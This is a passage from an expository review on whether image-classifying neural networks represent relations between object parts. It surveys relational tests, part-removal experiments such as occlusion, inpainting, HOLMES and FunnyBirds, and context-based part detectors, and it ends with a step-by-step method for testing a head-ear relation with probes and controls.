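Baker, Garrigan and colleagues (2023), in *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, asked whether ConvNets have trouble with relations more generally. They took AlexNet and ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet and trained them further on three tasks with artificial pictures:

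- Two blob-like outlines appear, and the network has to classify them as the same shape or different shapes.
- A dot appears among fragments of contour and one closed figure, and the network has to classify it as inside or outside the figure.
- Two polygons appear, one with a dot in it, and the network has to classify the dotted polygon as having more or fewer sides than the other.

The first task used 20 outlines, varied in size and position across 20,000 pictures. When only AlexNet's last layer was trained, it got 54.4 per cent of held-out pictures right, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The last layer therefore could not easily use the output of the earlier layers to compare shapes. Training all the layers raised accuracy to 82.2 per cent, but accuracy was close to chance on new kinds of shape.

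The results on the dot task were similar. Retraining only the last layer left accuracy at chance. Retraining every layer raised it to 74 per cent, and to about 66 per cent on two new kinds of figure. Follow-up tests indicated that this partial success did not come from detecting whether the dot was enclosed.

Networks whose layers could all change learned the task with polygons of three to five sides but fell to chance with polygons of six to ten. Their initial success may not have required comparing the two polygons, because a dotted triangle always has fewer sides than the other polygon and a dotted pentagon always has more. If all six possible pairings are equally common, a network that uses these two rules and always answers "more" for a dotted quadrilateral will be right 83 per cent of the time, but this strategy doesn't help with a dotted octagon.

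People learned all three relations from relatively few examples and applied them to the new shapes without difficulty.

These tasks concern relations between separate things, so they are only indirect evidence about parts and wholes. But they suggest why a network might learn where a snout belongs without learning "below" as a general relation. Baker and colleagues point out that convolution is local and literal: it combines particular values at particular places. For example, InceptionV1's weights tie windows to places above wheels. The network could have other weights that tie eyes to places above snouts without representing the two arrangements as cases of the same relation.

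Baker and colleagues also recall an earlier experiment in which they trained networks to distinguish squares from circles. The networks then classified a large square with edges made of small curved pieces as a circle, and a large circle with an outline made of small corners as a square. The pieces determined the answer, and their arrangement had little influence. The result was fairly consistent across AlexNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-50.

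### The same test on newer networks

MindSet: Vision, a toolbox by Biscione and colleagues, makes the test of coordinate and relational changes easier to run on any image network. It contains shapes from Hummel and Stankiewicz's fifth experiment, redrawn in white lines on a plain background, and programs that compare activations layer by layer.

Biscione and colleagues tested 15 networks. Seven were ConvNets (two ResNets, two ResNeXts and three of the newer ConvNeXts), six were transformers, and two were FocalNets, which gather context from across the image in a different way. None of these types showed the human pattern, in which the coordinate variant is closer to the original than the relational variant is.

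Biscione and colleagues take their main results for each network from the layer with the largest difference between conditions. This should make an effect easier to find, so the failure is somewhat more convincing than if they had tested only the last layer. But they describe their analyses as superficial and expect that researchers can build networks that pass many of the tests.

The two large ConvNeXts were the highest-ranked models at the time on Brain-Score, a benchmark of how well networks predict brain activity and behaviour. A network can therefore predict human responses to ordinary pictures without separating relations from coordinates as people do.

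Some of the 15 networks had been trained on large collections of captioned images, and this kind of training was associated with high scores on the visual anagrams. Telling a wolf from an elephant by layout may therefore be a different ability from treating a change of relation as special. A network could record precise coordinates for every piece of the wolf without sorting them into categories such as "above" and "beside". Giving both tests to the same networks would show whether some have one ability without the other.

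A related test concerns where one part ends and another begins. When two shapes meet at a point, people see the figure as more like the original if it is split at that point than if it is cut through one of the shapes. Biscione and colleagues report that Jacob and colleagues (2021) did not find this preference in VGG-16. Biscione and colleagues' toolbox includes a version of this test, with familiar shapes such as triangles and with unfamiliar blobs, but they did not include it in the nine experiments they ran.

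### Shape properties that networks do pick out

ConvNets nevertheless share some of people's judgements about shape. Kubilius and colleagues tested three ConvNets on shapes without names as well as on silhouettes. One set of nine shapes combined three overall proportions (tall, square and wide) with three styles (spiky, smooth and blocky). People group such shapes mainly by style, although shapes with the same proportions share more pixels. The networks' later layers also tended to group them by style.

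In another experiment, people rated the similarity of 36 unrecognizable letters from six invented fonts. The ConvNets' activations predicted the ratings as well as possible, given how much people disagreed with each other. Simpler methods that compared pixels or edges did worse.

The experiment most relevant to relations used 22 sets of three simple solid shapes. Each set had an original, a variant with a changed "non-accidental" property, and a variant with a changed measurement. A non-accidental property survives most changes of viewpoint. For example, a straight edge looks straight from nearly anywhere, while how curved an edge looks depends on the viewing angle. People find the non-accidental change more noticeable, even though it usually altered the picture no more than the change in measurement, and often less. All three ConvNets placed the non-accidental variant further from the original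 more often than chance, and some layers did so in every set.

This resembles the distinction between relational and coordinate changes. Going from curved to straight is a change of category, like going from above to below, while curving a little more is only a change of degree. Biscione and colleagues also found sensitivity to non-accidental properties in most of the results from their newer networks, though the pattern varied across layers. So networks can respond more strongly to a change of category than to a change of degree, but they seem to do so more for the shape of a single part than for the relation between two parts.

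Local filters may make it easier for a network to detect whether an edge is straight than whether one line is above another. A filter can detect straightness within a small patch, and straightness helps to identify many things in photographs. Comparing the positions of two lines may require information from places farther apart in the image.

Even for single parts, the networks didn't fully match people. Kubilius and colleagues' networks tended not to treat a straight main axis as very different from a curved one, though people reliably notice that change. The researchers also caution that sensitivity to non-accidental properties doesn't imply that a network represents objects as parts joined by relations.

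### Are line figures a fair test?

These networks learned from photographs full of colour and texture, so their responses to a few white lines may reveal little about how they process a photograph of a dog. Some evidence supports this objection. *The representation of object drawings and sketches* (2020) reports that ConvNets trained on photographs classify drawings poorly, partly because their later layers rely on texture. *From photos to sketches* (2022) compared VGG-16's activations with people's similarity judgements and found that they matched best for photographs.

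But the 2020 study also found that retraining only the later layers on drawings was enough for the networks to recognize them, so the earlier layers had retained useful information about drawn shapes. This makes it less likely that the networks fail to distinguish relational changes merely because they get no useful information from drawings.

Two other findings suggest that artificial pictures don't fully explain the failures. Malhotra and colleagues trained networks with relations as the decisive clue, but the networks still showed no general sensitivity to relations. The newer networks in MindSet: Vision showed some human-like results for other simple shapes, including partly hidden squares and circles. If artificial pictures were the whole problem, one would expect the networks to fail those tests too.

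The mismatch also appears with three-dimensional objects. Bowers and colleagues review two studies in which people judged the similarity of unfamiliar objects made of several parts. In one, networks predicted people's choices less than 58 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. In the other, the best network reached 64 per cent, compared with 87 for a model that infers an object's three-dimensional shape. Bowers and colleagues think the networks' neglect of part relations is a likely cause. However, these studies did not isolate relations, so other differences in how networks represent solid objects might explain the gap.

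Baker and colleagues used artificial pictures because it would be hard to find enough photographs that differ only in one relation, and a network could use some other clue that goes with that relation. For instance, dogs photographed with their heads below their bodies are often eating or sniffing the ground, so a network could rely on a bowl or some grass instead of the position of the head.

A more serious difficulty is that overall similarity, like a label, can hide a small but important signal.

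 Suppose a layer has 1,000 units, all with an activation of 1 for the original shape. The relational variant switches off 10 of them, which respond only to whether one line is above the other. The coordinate variant switches off 100 units that track exact positions. The cosine similarities with the original are then

relational variant: √0.99 ≈ 0.995

coordinate variant: √0.90 ≈ 0.949.

On this measure, the network scores as less human-like than one that treats both changes equally, even though it has ten units devoted to the relation. A later layer could give those ten units large weights and the other hundred little or no weight.

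Kubilius and colleagues draw a similar distinction between information that a classifier could extract from a network and information that dominates the network's representation. Similarity scores measure the second kind, so they can test whether a network groups shapes as people do, but they can't show that the network lacks a signal for "above". The retraining experiments partly address this limitation. Retraining could have made use of any such signal for sameness or enclosure, but Baker and colleagues' networks still failed to apply those relations reliably to new shapes.

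### Building comparison into the network

If training on labels doesn't produce a general sensitivity to relations, adding a component designed for comparing things may not either. Bowers and colleagues describe a test of a relation network, which has such a component. The network was trained on all but one of several sets of pictures, with a different set left out each time. It failed to judge "same" and "different" on some of the sets left out.

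*Relational Constraints On Neural Networks Reproduce Human Biases towards Abstract Geometric Regularity* (2023) had more success with a narrower task, finding the odd one out among six four-sided figures. People find this easier when the figures are regular, as squares are, than when their sides and angles are all different. The researchers modified a ResNet so that it made its final decision using only a six-by-six table of similarities between the figures, without direct access to the features of any single figure.

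The network made fewer errors on more regular figures, as people do, when it was pre-trained on geometry but not when it had standard pre-training. The table compares whole figures, so it doesn't give the network a relation such as "above" between two sides of the same figure. But parallel sides and equal angles are relations within a figure, and the result shows that a network built on a ConvNet can develop a human-like sensitivity to them when its training favours this.

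## What happens to the whole when an expected part is removed?

Removing a part is the most direct test of whether a network depends on it. If a network's dog signal depends on the ear, the signal should fall when only the ear is removed. A large weight between two units is only indirect evidence of that dependence. In the largest test described below, hiding one expected part cut a VGG16's confidence in the object by nearly half on average. That figure probably overstates how much the parts matter, because hiding a part also adds something unnatural to the picture. Networks also lose confidence when backgrounds and companion objects are removed.

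### Covering the ear

The simplest way to remove an ear from a picture is to cover it with a patch of one colour. A ConvNet can't skip a region, because its filters slide across the whole picture, so researchers have to fill the region with something. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, showed that the fill itself can change the network's answer. They blacked out squares of 16 by 16 pixels in ImageNet photographs and gave the results to a ResNet-50. As the number of black squares grew, the network's answers shifted towards a few unrelated categories, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. The answers changed quickly even when the researchers covered the least relevant squares first. With a quarter of the picture covered, the answers had little connection to the original object.

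Jain and colleagues then examined LIME, a popular method that ranks regions of a picture by hiding random combinations of them. Hiding the regions that LIME ranked highest changed ResNet-50's answer about as often as hiding regions chosen at random. The effect of the black squares had obscured any difference in importance between the regions.

Training a ResNet-50 on photographs with half of their squares blacked out greatly reduced the disruption caused by the squares themselves. But the retrained network may have learned to manage without a missing part, so it can't show how much the original network depended on that part. One small patch over an ear should do less damage than dozens of scattered squares, but the effect of losing the ear may also be small. Covering an unimportant area with a patch of the same size would help separate the two effects.

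A patch can also leave evidence of what it covers. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, took 1,000 photographs of birds, covered the whole bird using several fill methods, and tested an Inception-v3 network on the resulting images.

| What replaced the bird | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing (original photograph) | 92.3% |
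| A blurred version of the bird | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Background painted by a generative model | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

A bird filled in with grey keeps its outline, and so does an ear covered by a grey patch that follows its edge. Random noise gave the lowest accuracy, but this doesn't make it the cleanest method, since the noise itself may push the network towards other categories.

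### Painting the ear out

A generative model can fill the hole left by a removed part with something plausible, such as more fur or sky, but it may put the part back. In one of Agarwal and Nguyen's examples, a grey square over part of a freight car lowered the network's probability for "freight car" from 0.832 to 0.391. The generative model filled the same hole with more freight car. A model filling a gap at the top of a dog's head might likewise paint a new ear, and an unchanged score would then not show whether the network depends on the ear.

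Results can also vary from one edit to the next. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) describes tests of a harbour seal detector. Replacing a seal with painted ice eliminated all detections in 36 of 44 images, but in some cases the detector became more confident about a neighbouring seal. When the researchers tried to replace seals with boats, two similar-looking edits of the same picture could have opposite results, with no detection in one and a detection at 0.45 confidence in the other. Testing several edits of each photograph is therefore safer than testing one.

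Editing an image can leave traces even when it removes nothing. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026), which tests models that handle both images and text, controls for this by having the same editing program process the picture with an instruction to preserve its content. The same control would work for ears. If repainting a dog's head with its ear intact lowers the network's dog score by 0.5, and repainting it without the ear lowers the score by 0.8, only about 0.3 of the drop is due to the missing ear.

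### Silencing the ear signal

Researchers can also change the activations inside the network instead of editing the photograph. Setting an ear filter to zero can remove too little if other filters carry the same signal, as they apparently did in Finzel and colleagues' teapot network. It can also remove too much if the filter responds to something else, as InceptionV1's cat-face unit does.

Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, used a gentler intervention. They ran a network on a picture with some cue and on a matching picture without it. Then, at one layer at a time, they replaced the activations at the cue's location with those from the second picture and measured how much of the cue's effect this undid:

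share undone = (s − s′) / (s − s₀),

where s is the category's score for the original picture, s₀ the score for the picture without the cue, and s′ the score after the replacement. If the scores are 8, 5 and 5.6, the replacement undoes 2.4 of the 3 points, or 80 per cent.

In ResNet-50, silencing the cue's own location in the feature maps worked in the earlier layers. It typically undid little of the cue's effect from about 61 per cent of the way through the network for pictures of birds, and from 66 per cent for pictures of cars. By then the effect had spread to other locations, as one would expect from growing receptive fields. An experimenter who silenced only the ear's own location in a late layer could therefore wrongly conclude that the network doesn't depend on the ear. Wang and Lu's cues were backgrounds and companion objects, so the depth may be different for an ear.

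### Hiding the parts of horses and cars

Dibitonto, Garcea and colleagues (2024), in *HOLMES*, applied the first method, covering, to a large number of parts. They tested a VGG16 trained on ImageNet, and took the list of parts for each category from a knowledge base or from existing part labels. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Collect pictures of each part, by cropping labelled photographs or by searching the web for phrases such as "sorrel head" (a sorrel is a reddish-brown horse).
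2. Keep VGG16's convolutional layers as they are, and train new final layers on top of them to tell the parts apart.
3. Locate each part in a photograph of the whole object with Grad-CAM, which makes a heat map of the areas that raise a given score, and keep the hottest 17 per cent of the pixels.
4. Fill those pixels with grey and measure how far the original VGG16's score for the category falls.

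Because the convolutional layers stay the same, the part detectors can use only features VGG16 had already learned. The detectors distinguished parts fairly well, with an average F1 score of 0.9 for 13 categories from PASCAL-Part and 0.7 for 81 categories from ImageNet.

| Fall in the category's score | PASCAL-Part | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all parts | 49% | 42% |
| Most important part in each photograph | 82% | 73% |

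Hiding an animal's head, tail or legs often lowered the score by a large amount. For vehicles, hiding the doors, wheels or windows had the largest effects. People would name these parts too. But the effect varied greatly between categories. Hiding the most important part lowered the score by an average of 95 per cent for Persian cats and only 23 per cent for zebras.

The figure for Persian cats may partly reflect ImageNet's inclusion of four other kinds of domestic cat. The score for "Persian cat" can drop sharply when the network can no longer distinguish a Persian from a Siamese, even if it still has strong evidence that the image shows a cat.

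The percentages are also too large to be separate contributions. A typical PASCAL-Part object has about four parts, and four falls of 49 per cent add up to 196 per cent. The network may need several parts together, so that removing any one of them causes a large fall, or the patches may hide more than the named part. Under the cut-off, a thin tail gets about as many grey pixels as a torso, so its patch will often cover part of the body. Dibitonto and colleagues note that the patches for a sorrel's legs and hooves were very similar, and that a patch for legs can include the grass beneath them. They also observed that areas of constant colour slightly bias the network towards objects of a similar shape, which is a milder version of the problem with black squares.

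Erasing pixels in the order given by the combined part maps lowered VGG16's score much faster than erasing random pieces of the picture. However, an ordinary Grad-CAM map of the whole object, not divided into parts, worked about as well. So there is good evidence that the hidden regions affected VGG16's score, but weaker evidence that they did so because they contained a tail or a leg.

It is harder to tell which expected parts don't matter, because a part missing from one of these explanations may be unimportant or may have a poor detector. In one photograph of a jaguar, hiding the fur or the tail lowered the score substantially. The head had no effect because HOLMES failed to find it and so hid nothing. HOLMES also left out the legs and feet because their detectors were unreliable.

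HOLMES never tests ears separately, because it discards any part that lies wholly inside another, such as a cat's mouth or whiskers, and keeps only the head. Removing the head also removes the ears, eyes and snout. This test therefore could not distinguish the toy head unit, which depends far more on the eye and snout than on the ear, from a unit that relied on the ear alone.

### Birds with removable beaks

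Researchers can remove a part from a computer-drawn object without leaving a patch by drawing the same scene again without that part. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) uses cartoon birds with a plain body and five removable parts. The birds can have any of 4 beaks, 3 pairs of eyes, 4 pairs of feet, 9 tails and 6 pairs of wings, which allows 2,592 combinations. The researchers picked 50 combinations at random as "species" and drew 50,000 training pictures and 500 test pictures, with varied lighting, viewpoints and background objects.

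A beakless bird could still confuse a network trained only on complete birds. Hesse and colleagues therefore removed zero to five random parts from each bird in half of the training pictures. They labelled each incomplete bird with every species it could belong to, giving each species equal probability. A beak alone, for example, usually fits about a quarter of the species.

VGG16 named 99 per cent of the birds correctly and ResNet-50 almost all of them when all five parts were present, but accuracy was no better than guessing when all five were removed. The networks therefore depended on the parts as a set, and the random backgrounds gave them little else to use.

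Hesse and colleagues also removed smaller sets of parts to grade methods that explain a network's answers. One of the best was a version of Integrated Gradients, which assigns each pixel a share of the network's score. The table shows what happened when they removed the parts this method marked as important, and when they kept only those parts.

| Network | Answer changed when they removed the marked parts | Answer stayed the same when they kept only the marked parts |
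|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 97% | 99% |
| ResNet-50 | 91% | 97% |

So a few parts were usually both necessary and sufficient for a network's answer. Removing a background object lowered each network's score for the correct species by less than 5 per cent in at least 99 per cent of cases.

Removing a single part should not have such a large effect, even in a perfect network. If the tail is missing, another species fits the remaining parts only if it has the same beak, eyes, feet and wings, as 8 of the other 2,591 possible combinations of parts do. With 49 other species, the expected number that fit is 49 × 8 / 2,591, or about 0.15. If the eyes are missing instead, it is only about 0.04. The four remaining parts therefore usually identify the species, so an ideal network would give almost the same answer as before, even if it had learned exactly which tail belongs to which bird.

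FunnyBirds also shows why researchers can't rely on a heat map alone to tell how much a network depends on each part. Hesse and colleagues ranked the five parts by how much removing each one changed the score, then compared this ranking with the explanation's. For the version of Integrated Gradients in the table, their results imply an average rank correlation of 0.38 for VGG16 and only 0.06 for ResNet-50. The method was good at identifying a set of important parts but poor at showing which of them mattered most.

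These networks were trained on species that differ only in their parts, and on birds with parts missing. They show that standard ConvNets can depend on parts and largely ignore the background when doing so helps them classify the training pictures. ImageNet photographs, by contrast, have informative backgrounds, and very few show a dog without a head.

### What networks use besides parts

Agarwal and Nguyen's repainted photographs give one measure of how much the background contributes. After the generative model had painted over the bird, Inception-v3 still labelled 89 of the 1,000 photographs correctly, whereas random guessing among ImageNet's categories would get about one right. Traces of the bird may explain some of these correct labels, because another network had drawn the birds' outlines and could have missed an edge. But background features such as a marsh or a feeder also give clues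 to the species.

*Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk* (2018) reports a similar result for surrounding objects. Painting them out of photographs significantly changed the predictions of networks that classify pictures and of networks that outline objects.

Wang and Lu report accuracies on two image collections where models are especially likely to rely on such cues. In Waterbirds, the type of bird usually matches a background of land or water. In UrbanCars, both the scene and a companion object usually match the type of car. The accuracies below are averages over a ResNet-50 and a transformer, each pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on these pictures in the ordinary way.

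| Test pictures | Waterbirds | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|
| Background and companion match the category | 98.1% | 98.3% |
| Group with the lowest accuracy | 75.8% | 47.7% |

Removing the cues from the UrbanCars pictures raised accuracy in the worst group to 63.8 per cent, but lowered it to 90.7 per cent where the cues had matched the car's category. Replacing the cue's activations inside the network, at a layer chosen separately for each picture, did better on both, at 77.3 and 96.5 per cent. So the networks must have had useful signals about the car itself, but the surroundings often outweighed them. Both collections deliberately tie the cues to the categories, so these figures show that networks will use such cues when they can, but they don't measure how much a network trained only on ImageNet relies on them.

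BagNets often use a companion, the angler's hands, to identify a tench. This doesn't show how much a VGG16 or an ordinary ResNet-50 relies on the hands. Painting the hands out of tench photographs and recording the change in the score would measure that.

Texture is harder to remove than a hand because it covers the whole object. This may explain the low figure for zebras in HOLMES, because hiding any one part leaves plenty of stripes elsewhere. The pictures of a cat with an elephant's skin are more direct evidence that texture matters, since ResNet-50 usually classifies them by the skin. However, parts and texture aren't always easy to separate. The knowledge base behind HOLMES lists fur as a part of a jaguar, along with the head and the tail.

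### When the whole supplies the part

The whole can also influence the part. An "ear" signal may rise because the rest of the head makes an ear likely there, even if a hat covers the ear. Two systems show that this kind of inference can be useful.

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2017), in *DeepVoting*, built a detector for 133 vehicle parts by adding two layers to the middle of a VGG-16. The first added layer detects 256 local patterns, such as a windscreen. In the second, each pattern votes for the parts that usually appear at a certain distance and direction from it. For example, in a side view of a car, a headlight votes for a wheel about 64 pixels to one side and 48 pixels lower. A missing pattern doesn't cast a vote against any part. The idea comes from earlier work such as *Visual Concepts and Compositional Voting* (2017), which argues that a hidden wheel shouldn't prevent a system from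 detecting the car's window.

The researchers trained the system only on unobstructed vehicles, then pasted unrelated objects over the test pictures. The table gives the average precision for DeepVoting, for a version that could also learn from the area around the vehicle, and for Faster R-CNN, a standard detector that proposes boxes and then classifies them.

| Share of the vehicle hidden | Faster R-CNN | DeepVoting | DeepVoting with surroundings |
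|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.6 | 72.0 | 74.0 |
| 20–40% | 48.3 | 53.7 | 58.0 |
| 40–60% | 35.0 | 42.6 | 46.9 |
| 60–80% | 23.0 | 31.6 | 35.2 |

In one picture, a bird completely covers a car's licence plate, but DeepVoting still locates the plate from the windscreen and other visible patterns. A researcher who checked only where the plate detector responded would conclude that it had detected a plate.

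In *Objects as context for detecting their semantic parts*, Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari gave a part detector information about the object around each part. A dark round patch is probably a wheel if it is on a car and probably not if it is on a dog. A car seen from the side should show a door but not a licence plate. They started with a detector built on AlexNet that classified each region by its own appearance, and added three kinds of information.

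| Information | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Appearance of the part only | 22.1 |
| With the object's category | 23.0 |
| With the part's expected location | 24.7 |
| With the object's appearance | 25.1 |
| With all three | 27.4 |

The gain of about 5 points is large for a task with such low scores. On partly hidden objects, the full system scored 17.2, compared with 13.7 using the part's appearance alone. Context may contribute even more than these differences suggest, because even the simplest detector used feature maps whose receptive fields extend well beyond a small part, so it could already have used the surroundings.

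Both systems learned from part labels, and their designers built them to use context. The evidence for ordinary classifiers is weaker. Vicarious' *Toward Learning a Compositional Visual Representation* (2017) describes a demonstration in which a VGG network was shown a picture of an airliner and a coffee mug. The researchers recorded the activations in the airliner's area of a late feature map, then moved the mug closer. The activations changed, so they didn't depend only on the airliner. This shows that a signal at one location can carry information about neighbouring locations. It doesn't show that a head raises an ear signal, and a mug beside an airliner is an unusual pairing.

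Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues provide more relevant evidence. They trained probes for horses on pictures without horses, and the probes' success suggests that an ordinary classifier's activations contain enough context to predict a missing object. Testing whether this also holds for a missing ear requires hiding the ear, leaving the rest of the head visible, and measuring how the ear signal changes.

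Networks may not need so much context to name objects. Vicarious also trained a ConvNet with a penalty for activations in an object's area that differed from those for the object alone. On 20 categories of medium-sized and large objects, this network classified pictures more accurately than the same kind of network trained without the penalty.

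## How can one network be tested for a single relation such as head and ear?

A reader with some programming experience could test a public ResNet-50 for the relation between head and ear using several hundred photographs, outlines of the ears and a group of volunteers. Most of the work goes into the controls, because without them an untrained network or a dog's collar can produce much of the same evidence as a real part relation.

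### Writing down the expectation first

The researcher should first write down what people expect, such as "a dog's head has two ears, at the top or sides, and a photograph usually shows at least one". The researcher should also list the exceptions, including hats, tight crops, heads in profile, and breeds such as basset hounds, whose ears hang below their eyes. Sorting the photographs by these exceptions before looking at activations makes it harder to explain away a failure.

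Before the test, the researcher should also fix the layer, the thresholds, the mask size and the smallest effect that will count, because such choices can change the conclusion. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compares 7,561 defensible analyses of the same model on the same task. Two analyses picked at random gave different conclusions 73 per cent of the time, well above the 20 per cent limit set in advance. The most common conclusion was that many components in the early layers were responsible, and the next most common was that a few components in the late layers were. Someone who tried several analyses and reported only the clearest could have reached either conclusion.

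### Finding an ear signal

The next step is to train one concept probe for ears and another for heads. The ear probe's negative examples should include heads without visible ears. Otherwise, the probe could score well by detecting heads. Even then, high accuracy may come from the probe's own ability to learn rather than from what the network represents.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a way to check this. They trained probes on the activations of ELMo, a language model, to label words with 45 parts of speech, such as noun or verb. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn these labels only by memorizing which word has which. The difference between the two results is the probe's selectivity:

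selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes did equally well on the real labels, but the large one could memorize almost any labelling, so its success is much weaker evidence about ELMo. A linear probe is therefore a sensible choice for ears. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still presents control tasks as a baseline for probes.

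Words recur but individual photographs don't, so a control task for ears could assign its random labels by breed. The researcher could toss a coin for each breed, which might label every corgi "yes" and every beagle "no", and then test the probe on new photographs of the same breeds. If the probe gets 85 per cent right on real ears and 80 per cent right on the random labels, its selectivity is the difference, only 5 points.

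Low selectivity doesn't prove that the network lacks an ear signal. ImageNet training teaches a network to tell breeds apart, which may make random breed labels easy to learn. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a similar problem with words. One type of probe reached 74 per cent on random labels, which made it look the least selective of the probes compared, although another test had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels comes only from the probe.

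### Comparing with untrained networks

An untrained network has the same layers as the trained one but random weights. It can't classify images, but it may still contain signals that a probe can use. Baek, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, examined 100 untrained AlexNets. On average, 250 of the 43,264 units in the last convolutional layer responded more strongly to faces than to hands, horns, flowers and chairs, even in pictures matched for brightness, contrast, size and position. A classifier trained on these units detected faces about as well as one trained on the whole layer. After ordinary ImageNet training, the face units were less selective on average.

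The baseline differs between concepts. *Challenging the Classical View* reports that features from an untrained ConvNet identified facial expressions only about 16 per cent of the time, close to chance. The researcher therefore can't use a result for faces as the baseline for ears, and has to train an ear probe on untrained copies of the ResNet-50.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) sets out a simple test for this comparison. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The test computes

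p = (1 + number of untrained copies that do at least as well) / (1 + number of copies).

If none of 20 copies with random weights matches the trained network's score, p is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. In one demonstration, probes on every layer of BERT, a trained language model, predicted whether film reviews were positive clearly better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 copies with random weights.

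If the trained network beat the untrained copies, this would suggest that training improved the ear signal, but not that the network uses it. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) trained a VGG-16 to classify skin conditions, then added the image of a microscope lens to some of the test photographs. The network had never seen the lens image in training, so it could not have learned to rely on it. But a linear probe assigned the lens image more importance as its correlation with melanoma in the test photographs increased, up to 12 per cent of the total for all the concepts tested. Early filters respond to many kinds of edges and colours, so later activations can carry information that doesn't affect the network's answer.

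### Looking beyond the strongest responses

Checking an ear signal only by looking at the photographs that activate it most can mislead. For one AlexNet unit, the top images were nearly all monarch butterflies. But when Gale and colleagues looked for the threshold that best separated monarchs from everything else, more than 99 per cent of the photographs above it did not show monarchs. Only about one in 580 of all the photographs showed a monarch, so even a modest rate of false alarms produced far more wrong detections than right ones.

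Images generated to excite a unit can also mislead about what the unit detects. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks in which these images showed arbitrary patterns unrelated to the unit's behaviour on photographs. They also found that ordinary networks process generated images very differently from natural ones. A generated image of a floppy ear therefore suggests that a unit may detect ears, but the unit still has to be tested.

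A better check uses the full range of photographs to measure how often the signal is active when an ear is visible, when a head is visible but its ears are not, and when there is no head. If the first two rates are similar, the "ear" signal is probably a head signal.

### An invented example with a collar

Suppose the ear and head signals pass these checks. The researcher then runs the network on 1,000 photographs and counts how often the head signal is active when the ear signal is. The researcher does the same with a collar signal, since a collar often appears near a dog's head but isn't part of it. The numbers in this example are invented.

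| Photographs | Number | Head signal active | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 500 | 0.50 |
| Ear signal active | 200 | 180 | 0.90 |
| Collar signal active | 100 | 92 | 0.92 |

The head signal often occurs with the ear signal, but it occurs about as often with the collar signal, so co-activation doesn't distinguish a part of the head from something that is merely near it. The head signal is active on 90 per cent of the photographs with an ear signal, compared with half of all photographs. The collar result differs from the ear result by only 2 points. With samples of this size, the margin of error is about 4 points for the ear and 5 for the collar, so that difference could be due to chance.

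In the other direction, the ear signal is active on 180 of the 500 photographs with a head signal, or 36 per cent, and the collar signal on 18 per cent. This difference is also weak evidence, because it may only show that ears are visible more often than collars.

The ear probe may also respond partly to collars if most of the dogs in its training photographs wear them. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) describes this problem for beards and neckties, which often appear together in photographs of men. Probes for the two concepts tend to have similar weights, although the two look nothing alike. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) points out that a measurement of one such concept then includes the effect of the other without any indication.

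The remedy is to collect roughly equal numbers of photographs of dogs with an ear and a collar, an ear only, a collar only and neither. If that isn't possible, a statistical method may be able to separate the effects of the ear and the collar. Rane and colleagues' method, ICON, divides the variation in a layer's activations among all the listed concepts at once, instead of testing each one alone. They tried it on a network that relied on the microscope mark and had been trained on images without timestamps. In the test photographs, a timestamp often accompanied the mark. The more often the two appeared together, the more importance a linear probe assigned to the timestamp, while ICON's estimate stayed below 1 per cent.

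ICON assigns shared variation to whichever concept contributes most. This works well for a timestamp that the network ignores. But an ear shares much of its variation with the head, so ICON could attribute some of the ear's contribution to the head.

### Masking the ear and an equal patch

To measure how much the head score depends on the ear, the researcher masks the ear and records how far the score falls, then does the same with a patch of equal size on a plain area of the head, such as the cheek. In the invented example, masking the ear lowers the head score by 6 per cent, and masking the cheek patch lowers it by 5 per cent. Almost all of the fall therefore comes from covering part of the head, and there is little sign that the ear itself matters. Masking the collar, and then a patch of equal size beside it, would show whether the head score depends on the collar.

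The ear signal needs its own check because masking the ear may not remove it. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) studied networks that first predict named concepts and then use them to choose a label. They masked either the region relevant to a concept or the region of an unrelated concept, and compared how much the prediction for the first concept changed. Many of the networks used information from outside the relevant region. In the head–ear test, the ear signal should fall sharply when the ear is masked and hardly at all when the cheek is masked. If the ear signal stays high with the ear masked, the head score may also stay high because the network has inferred the ear from the surrounding area.

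Silencing the ear signal inside the network requires no mask, but the signal may survive this too. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, illustrates this with a layer that stores the same value twice, as (y, y), and a probe that reads the first copy. Setting that copy to zero disables the probe, but a new probe can read the second copy perfectly, and so can the rest of the network.

Jiang found this pattern in small sequence models, which are not ConvNets. After Jiang removed the direction that a probe had used, a newly trained probe recovered the original accuracy in every case examined. Removing further directions until no linear probe worked had a much larger effect. Two pretrained models lost 71 and 89 per cent of their accuracy, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it by less than 3 per cent.

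After silencing the ear signal, a researcher should therefore train a new ear probe and compare the damage with that from removing random directions. In AlexNet, the weights that pick out ears are similar to those that pick out dogs, so removing every trace of "ear" may also remove part of "head". Removing an equal number of directions for another part, such as the snout, would show whether the damage is specific to the ear.

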